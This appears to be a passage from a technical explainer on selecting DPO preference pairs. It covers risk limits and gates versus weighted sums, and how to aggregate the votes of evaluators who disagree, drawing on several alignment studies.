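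This can happen with the biographies. If the weighted sum subtracts two points for each false claim, it pairs B with F, and the policy learns to favour B. If it subtracts three, B still comes first but A becomes the loser, so the policy learns to favour D. A test of the selected answers couldn't distinguish the two weights.

The gate limited the policy's risk only partly. About 80% of designs from the policy trained with the gate were feasible, up from 26% before training, but the equal-weight policy reached 87%. The gate had to select four winners for every requirement, even if fewer than four designs passed, so only 57% of its winning designs were feasible.

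Matching the two contrasts doesn't always work. In a preregistered test, Cieślak and Łubiński trained models to design programs that process heart recordings within limits on time and memory. They chose a weight that balanced the two contrasts without using the gate as a reference. With the Phi model, this weight scored 0.523, compared with 0.715 for the gate. The results for Llama and Gemma are hard to interpret because their gated policies did no better than the 0.512 scored by giving the same program for every requirement. The weight that selected best did well this time, scoring 0.719 with Phi, and it shared 80% of its pairs with the gate.

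The choice between a gate and a sum can also make little difference. On GSM8K, one score measured whether an answer was correct and the other whether it was in the required format. Using the sum or the gate produced almost identical pairs, and the resulting policies succeeded 64.7% of the time with the sum and 64.2% with the gate. A developer who can build pairs with a gate has little reason to search for a weight that produces similar pairs, but the engine results suggest checking the average contrasts with either method.

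### Wrong risk scores and discarded prompts

A limit on risk controls errors only as well as its score detects them. Liu and colleagues' high-confidence flag was correct only about 29% of the time on individual claims, and it found about 18% of the real contradictions. Flagged claims were still several times as likely as others to be wrong, so the flag was useful for comparing whole summaries, but it would be a poor basis for promising that the winners contain at most one error.

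Missed errors matter more in large pools. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 30% of false claims, independently, and an answer passes if the checker finds at most one false claim in it. An answer with four false claims passes about 8% of the time. In a pool with twenty such answers, at least one will pass about 83% of the time. An answer that passes this way may then win, because the checker counts its missed errors as true claims, which raises the answer's support.

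A score can rank responses well and still be unsuitable for a particular rule. Cieślak and Łubiński multiplied the feasibility logits of one set of designs by constants from 0.01 to 100, which left their ranking unchanged. The share of successful designs picked by the equal-weight sum fell from 54% to 16% as the constant increased. This rescaling does not affect a gate at 50%, because multiplying a logit by a positive number never changes its sign. But if the critic were overconfident about every design, the gate would let too many through.

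Strict limits can also discard the prompts on which the policy makes the most errors, which are the ones it most needs to learn from. If half of a policy's responses to a prompt meet the limit, a pool of eight will almost always contain one that does, but if only 5% meet it, two thirds of such pools will contain none. Liu and colleagues' conditions removed 647 of their 2,160 prompts, or 30%.

Larger pools would recover some of these prompts, as would corrected answers, such as a copy of A without its false claims. The gate in the engine experiment subtracts points instead of excluding designs, so it keeps every prompt but accepts some winners that break the limit. That may be reasonable when a solver will check the design later, but for a question about drug doses, dropping the prompt or writing a safe winner seems better.

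### Answers just under the limit

A rule that selects only for support within a limit does not reward staying well below that limit. If longer answers tend to have more supported and more false claims, the best permitted answer will often have as many errors as the limit allows, as B does with its one false claim. A policy that learns to produce such answers will sometimes exceed the limit, because its responses vary and the checker makes mistakes.

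Setting a stricter limit for selection than for deployment would leave some margin. A developer could also penalise risk below the limit, as Liu and colleagues' score does. Their winners averaged 0.48 contradicted claims, although the limit allowed two.

### Reusing a limit after the policy changes

A developer who trains in rounds may keep the same scores and limit while the policy changes. In the engine experiment, Cieślak and Łubiński ran a second round of DPO starting from one of the equal-weight policies. When they ranked designs by the equal-weight sum again, Answer@16 fell from an average of 0.596 after the first round to 0.335. When they used the gate instead, it reached 0.621. Most designs were feasible by then, so differences in the feasibility logit probably indicated little about quality, but they could still outweigh the mass score in the sum. With the gate, those differences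 don't count once a design has passed.

The risk score can also appear to get worse when it hasn't. Cieślak and Łubiński measured how often the critic's feasibility score ranked a successful design above an unsuccessful one. This figure, called the AUC, fell from 0.80 before training to 0.53 after DPO on the equal-weight pairs. Write *q* for the share of unsuccessful designs that are feasible but have the wrong mass. Then

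$$\mathrm{AUC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

*A*_own is the critic's accuracy against infeasible designs, and *A*_cross is its accuracy against feasible designs with the wrong mass. After training, *q* was 0.97. The critic still ranked successful designs above infeasible ones 97% of the time, but nearly all the comparisons were now with designs that failed only on mass, a failure that a feasibility score isn't meant to detect.

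Retraining the risk score on the new policy's outputs can make the score less accurate. Cieślak and Łubiński tried this with the heart-recording programs, using overall success as the label. The retrained scores' AUC for detecting programs that broke the limits fell from 1.00 to between 0.52 and 0.91. When a selector used these scores as a gate, it chose programs that broke the limits 1 to 6 percentage points more often. Correct labels didn't always prevent this, because the new policy produced too few failures to learn from. Adding examples from the original policy did, so a developer who expects to train for several rounds should keep the early failures and test the risk score on them separately.

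## Counting support among evaluators who disagree

People often disagree about which response is better, whereas a false claim is false for every reader. When a panel of people or language models judges a response, support is the share who approve of it and risk is the share who strongly object. Votes are harder to interpret than claims because a vote from someone who hardly cares looks the same as a vote from someone who finds the other response offensive.

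### Approval and pairwise support

Pairwise support is the share of evaluators who prefer the winner of a pair to the loser. Unlike approval, which applies to a single response, it depends on both responses and which one is chosen as the winner. A pair can have high pairwise support even if few evaluators approve of either response.

Suppose a user asks whether their town should ban cars from its centre. Response P argues for the ban, Q covers both sides, and R covers both sides but is badly organised. Ten evaluators rank the three responses and mark the ones they approve of:

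| Evaluators | Ranking | Approve of | Strongly object to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P | – |
| 3 | P, Q, R | P and Q | – |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q and R | P |

P has seven approvals, Q has six and R has three, so pairing the most approved response with the least approved gives (P, R). Only seven of the ten evaluators prefer P to R, and the other three strongly object to P. But all ten prefer Q to R, so a search for the pair with the most pairwise support returns (Q, R). A developer who chose P as the winner first would never consider that pair.

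Pairwise support can also lead to poor choices. Everyone might prefer a bad answer to the same bad answer with a spelling mistake, and the policy would learn little from that pair except spelling. Requiring a minimum share of evaluators to approve of the winner would prevent this. In the example, Q still qualifies if that minimum is half.

### What DPO learns from a split vote

After choosing a pair, a developer can keep every vote as a separate training example. For P and R, that gives seven examples in which P wins and three in which R wins, and their effects partly cancel. If a share *p* of the votes favours one response, the first training step in the log-linear model is 2*p* − 1 times as large as it would be with a unanimous vote. The step is therefore 40% as large with a 70% majority and 12% as large with a 56% majority.

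Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, trained two small models with DPO on synthetic conversations about global issues. The winning responses expressed opinions in proportion to one country's survey answers. The implicit reward gap rose on test pairs whose winner expressed the most common opinion, but it was negative and kept falling on pairs whose winner expressed the least common one. Some of this is unavoidable with a single policy, because when two people rank the same two responses in opposite orders, moving towards one person's ranking means moving away from the other's.

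A deeper problem is that votes don't record how much people care. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) models a population with several types of user, each with its own rewards. Each user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, but the population's combined choices generally don't. The aim is a policy with a high average reward across users. DPO can miss it because the logistic function flattens out, so a very strong preference produces hardly any more votes than a fairly strong one.

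DPO instead ranks responses by their Borda count, the average win rate described earlier, with the average now taken over random evaluators as well as sampled alternatives.

One of Shirali and colleagues' examples has two responses and two groups:

| Group | Reward for first response | Reward for second response |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of people | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10% of people | 0.5 | −10 |
| Average | 0.5 | −0.1 |

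The 90% majority slightly prefers the second response, and the minority finds it offensive. The first response has the higher average reward. But each person in the majority picks the second with probability σ(0.5), or 62%, and the minority almost never does, so the second wins 0.9 × 62% = 56% of the votes. Its Borda count is 0.53, compared with 0.47 for the first, if comparing a response with itself counts as half a win.

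With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives both responses equal probability, DPO gives the second response a probability of 56%. The best policy for average reward gives it 35%. DPO would prefer the first response only if the minority made up more than about 20% of the population, but the average reward favours the first response once the minority exceeds about 5%. If the minority's reward were −1,000 instead of −10, DPO would still give the second response 56%.

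No method can reliably recover the average reward from anonymous votes. The second response would also win 56% of the votes if everyone slightly preferred it, by a reward of 0.24, and in that case it would be better on average. Recording only the majority's verdict loses even more information. With a large panel, the second response would nearly always be the winner, and the dataset would contain almost no sign that 44% of the votes went to the first.

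### How a third response can reverse a ranking

In another example, there are two groups of equal size. One gives the first response a reward of 6 and the second a reward of 1, while the other gives them 3 and 9. The second response has the higher average reward (5 against 4.5) and wins 50.2% of the votes, so DPO slightly prefers it.

Adding a third response that both groups give a reward of 2 can reverse DPO's ranking of the first two. The third response is nobody's favourite, and the average rewards of the other two don't change. But the first response beats it 86% of the time and the second beats it only 63%, because one group likes the second response even less than the third. If the developer samples all three equally, the Borda counts are 0.62 for the first response and 0.55 for the second, so DPO now ranks the first higher. The third response needs to make up only about 1% of the samples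 to cause this reversal. A developer who adds weak responses to a pool as convenient losers may therefore change which of the stronger responses the policy prefers.

Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to check how often sampling matters. They estimated rewards from the answers and then varied how often each option appeared as an alternative. The Borda ranking could change for 306 questions (20%), and the top answer could change for 136. For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking. The options were survey answers rather than chatbot responses, so the rate in preference datasets could be quite different.

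### Five ways to handle disagreement

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested the effects of keeping or removing disagreement among raters. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity and four other qualities on a five-point scale. An uncensored language model had written the responses, so some were offensive. The 1,761 responses had about three raters each, and raters disagreed in 85% of cases.

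The researchers turned the toxicity ratings into DPO pairs in five ways and trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on each version. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in that score from the untrained models.

| Strategy | Ratings used for each response | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | Every individual rating | −0.242 |
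| Average | The mean, rounded to a point on the scale | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | The most common rating, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| Random selection | One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | The shared rating, if everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and they conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Dataset size probably explains part of the difference, because they don't report controlling for it. Keeping every rating uses 5,475 ratings, while requiring full consensus would leave only about 260 responses at the reported rate of disagreement.

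Averaging may have beaten majority voting because it takes account of how strongly people object. If two people give a response 2 for toxicity and a third gives it 5, the majority rating is 2 but the average is 3. Dataset size can't easily explain the difference, since both methods leave one rating per response. Majority voting also works poorly with three raters and a five-point scale, because all three may choose different ratings and the tie-break then picks one at random. That may be why it did only slightly better than random selection.

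When the researchers made the ratings less detailed, by reducing the scale to two points and dropping neutral ratings, toxicity fell by 0.198 instead of 0.242. A developer who collects only approval or disapproval may lose information in the same way.

The choice of raters mattered too, though less than the choice of strategy. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than models trained on men's. The experiments measured toxicity with an automatic judge. They didn't test whether people in the minority preferred the resulting models, so they don't show that keeping disagreement serves them better.

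### The case for majority selection

Majority voting makes most sense when a question has a correct answer. If eleven independent evaluators choose between two answers and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. That falls to about 25% if each evaluator is right only 40% of the time.

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to select pairs without an answer key. Three copies of a model answered a mathematics problem, read each other's reasoning and answered again. Responses that reached the majority's final answer became winners, and the others became losers. The researchers found that majority votes track accuracy more closely than the model's confidence does, as measured by the relative log-probabilities of its responses, and that training on the majority's answers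 worked about as well as training on the correct ones.

Debate seems to make the votes more useful. With DPO, pairs from debate raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 17.1 points, compared with 3.7 for pairs from a vote without debate. The debate training prompts also included the other copies' arguments, so better labels may not explain the whole difference.

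The method needs a reasonably capable model. Before training, three copies of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model all agreed on only 13.4% of GSM8K problems. No two copies agreed on another 45.6%, so the "majority" answer to those problems was chosen at random. Dropping them would be an obvious improvement. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, and Samanta and colleagues warn that the method could amplify existing biases.

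These results don't carry over directly to disagreements about values, where the minority may not be mistaken. Majority selection still has advantages there. It gives each person one vote, so nobody gains influence by exaggerating an objection, and a small group can't block a response that nearly everyone else wants. It also works with anonymous votes.

Using average reward requires stronger assumptions. In the Bradley-Terry model, the size of a preference comes from how consistently a person chooses, so a decisive person who cares little may count for more than a hesitant person who cares a lot. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that choosing how to combine preferences is a social and policy question as well as a technical one.

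### Penalising strong objections

A developer can subtract points for strong objections, or set a limit on them as in a risk-bounded rule. If each strong objection cancels one approval, P scores 4, Q scores 6 and R scores 3, so the pair becomes (Q, R). A limit of one strong objection gives the same pair.

This makes a better winner, but the choice of loser also matters, as it did with the biographies. Nobody strongly objects to Q or R, so pairing them teaches the policy only to seek approval, and the update favours P. Adding an equal number of pairs in which Q beats P also teaches the policy to avoid strong objections, and Q then gains the most.

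Penalising all disagreement would be a mistake, because disagreement about whether a response is good or excellent isn't a risk. Even penalising only strong objections could push the policy towards bland answers, or away from true statements that some people dislike.

Small panels also miss objections. If 10% of people would object to a response, a random panel of three has a 73% chance of including none of them. A random panel needs 22 people to have a 90% chance of including at least one. The developer could use a smaller panel by inviting members of particular groups, but would have to know in advance who is likely to object.

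### Protecting the worst-off group

Another option is to choose the response whose lowest reward from any group is highest. In the 90/10 example, the first response wins because its lowest reward is 0.5 and the second's is −10.

Shirali and colleagues object that comparisons alone can't determine which group is worst off. Comparisons reveal the difference between a group's rewards for two responses, but adding a constant to all of that group's rewards changes none of its votes. In the example, the two groups' rewards are 6 and 3 for the first response and 1 and 9 for the second. The lowest rewards are 3 and 1, so the first response wins. If we add 10 to both of the first group's rewards, the lowest become 3 and 9, and the second response wins. An average doesn't have this problem, because the constant raises every response's average by the same amount.

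Absolute ratings can help because a label such as "unacceptable" gives the groups a common reference point, but groups may use the same label differently. In Ali and colleagues' study, men had 18% lower odds than women of giving the same responses a higher toxicity rating.

Protecting the worst-off group can also make everyone else much worse off, because the rule ignores group size. A weighted average can give a disadvantaged group more influence without letting it decide every case, and its ranking stays the same when a constant is added to one group's rewards.

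### Keeping identities in the data

The developer can learn more by recording who cast each vote, or even just by linking two votes from the same person. In the 90/10 population, a random person asked twice would have a 35% chance of picking the second response both times. If everyone shared the same mild preference, the chance would be 31%. Shirali and colleagues use such links to estimate how much preferences vary and to correct the DPO loss. In a simulation with 40 possible responses, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise between three groups, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward. The correction is approximate, and they didn't test it on a language model.

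If a member of every group labels each pair, the developer can recover the average exactly, given enough data. To do this, the developer keeps only unanimous pairs and adjusts the DPO loss for the number of groups. This works because strong preferences make unanimous votes against them extremely rare. Suppose the 90/10 population consists of ten equal groups, nine of which share the majority's rewards. When all ten representatives agree, they favour the first response about 400 times as often as the second, but they agree on only about one vote in 6,400.

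Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any loss of this general kind that recovers the average reward must ignore every pair on which the groups disagree. This may help explain why full consensus did badly in the toxicity experiment, where data was limited. In Shirali and colleagues' test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model agreed with the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs after training on unanimous votes, compared with 67.4% after ordinary DPO. The voters were simulated, so the researchers could redraw votes until everyone agreed instead of discarding pairs.

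A more practical method is to train a reward model for each group, average their scores and use the result to relabel the pairs. This uses all the votes, but the developer has to train and store a separate model for every group.

Yao and colleagues keep the disagreement in the policy instead of averaging it. Their method, GDPO, trains the model to state a belief, such as how far it agrees with a proposal, and then write a response that fits. The model learns to state beliefs in the same proportions as the population. Opposing pairs no longer cancel, because a response can win when it follows one belief and lose when it follows another. Yao and colleagues report that GDPO moved the model's beliefs closer to the population's, while DPO moved them further away. However, the developer needs to know the belief behind each preference, and a user may get an answer based on a belief they don't share.

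All these methods also depend on having the right groups. Ali and colleagues measured how well people of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning agreed about toxicity. Agreement ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A reward model for women or for conservatives would therefore average over a lot of disagreement, and grouping people by how they vote might work better than by demographics.
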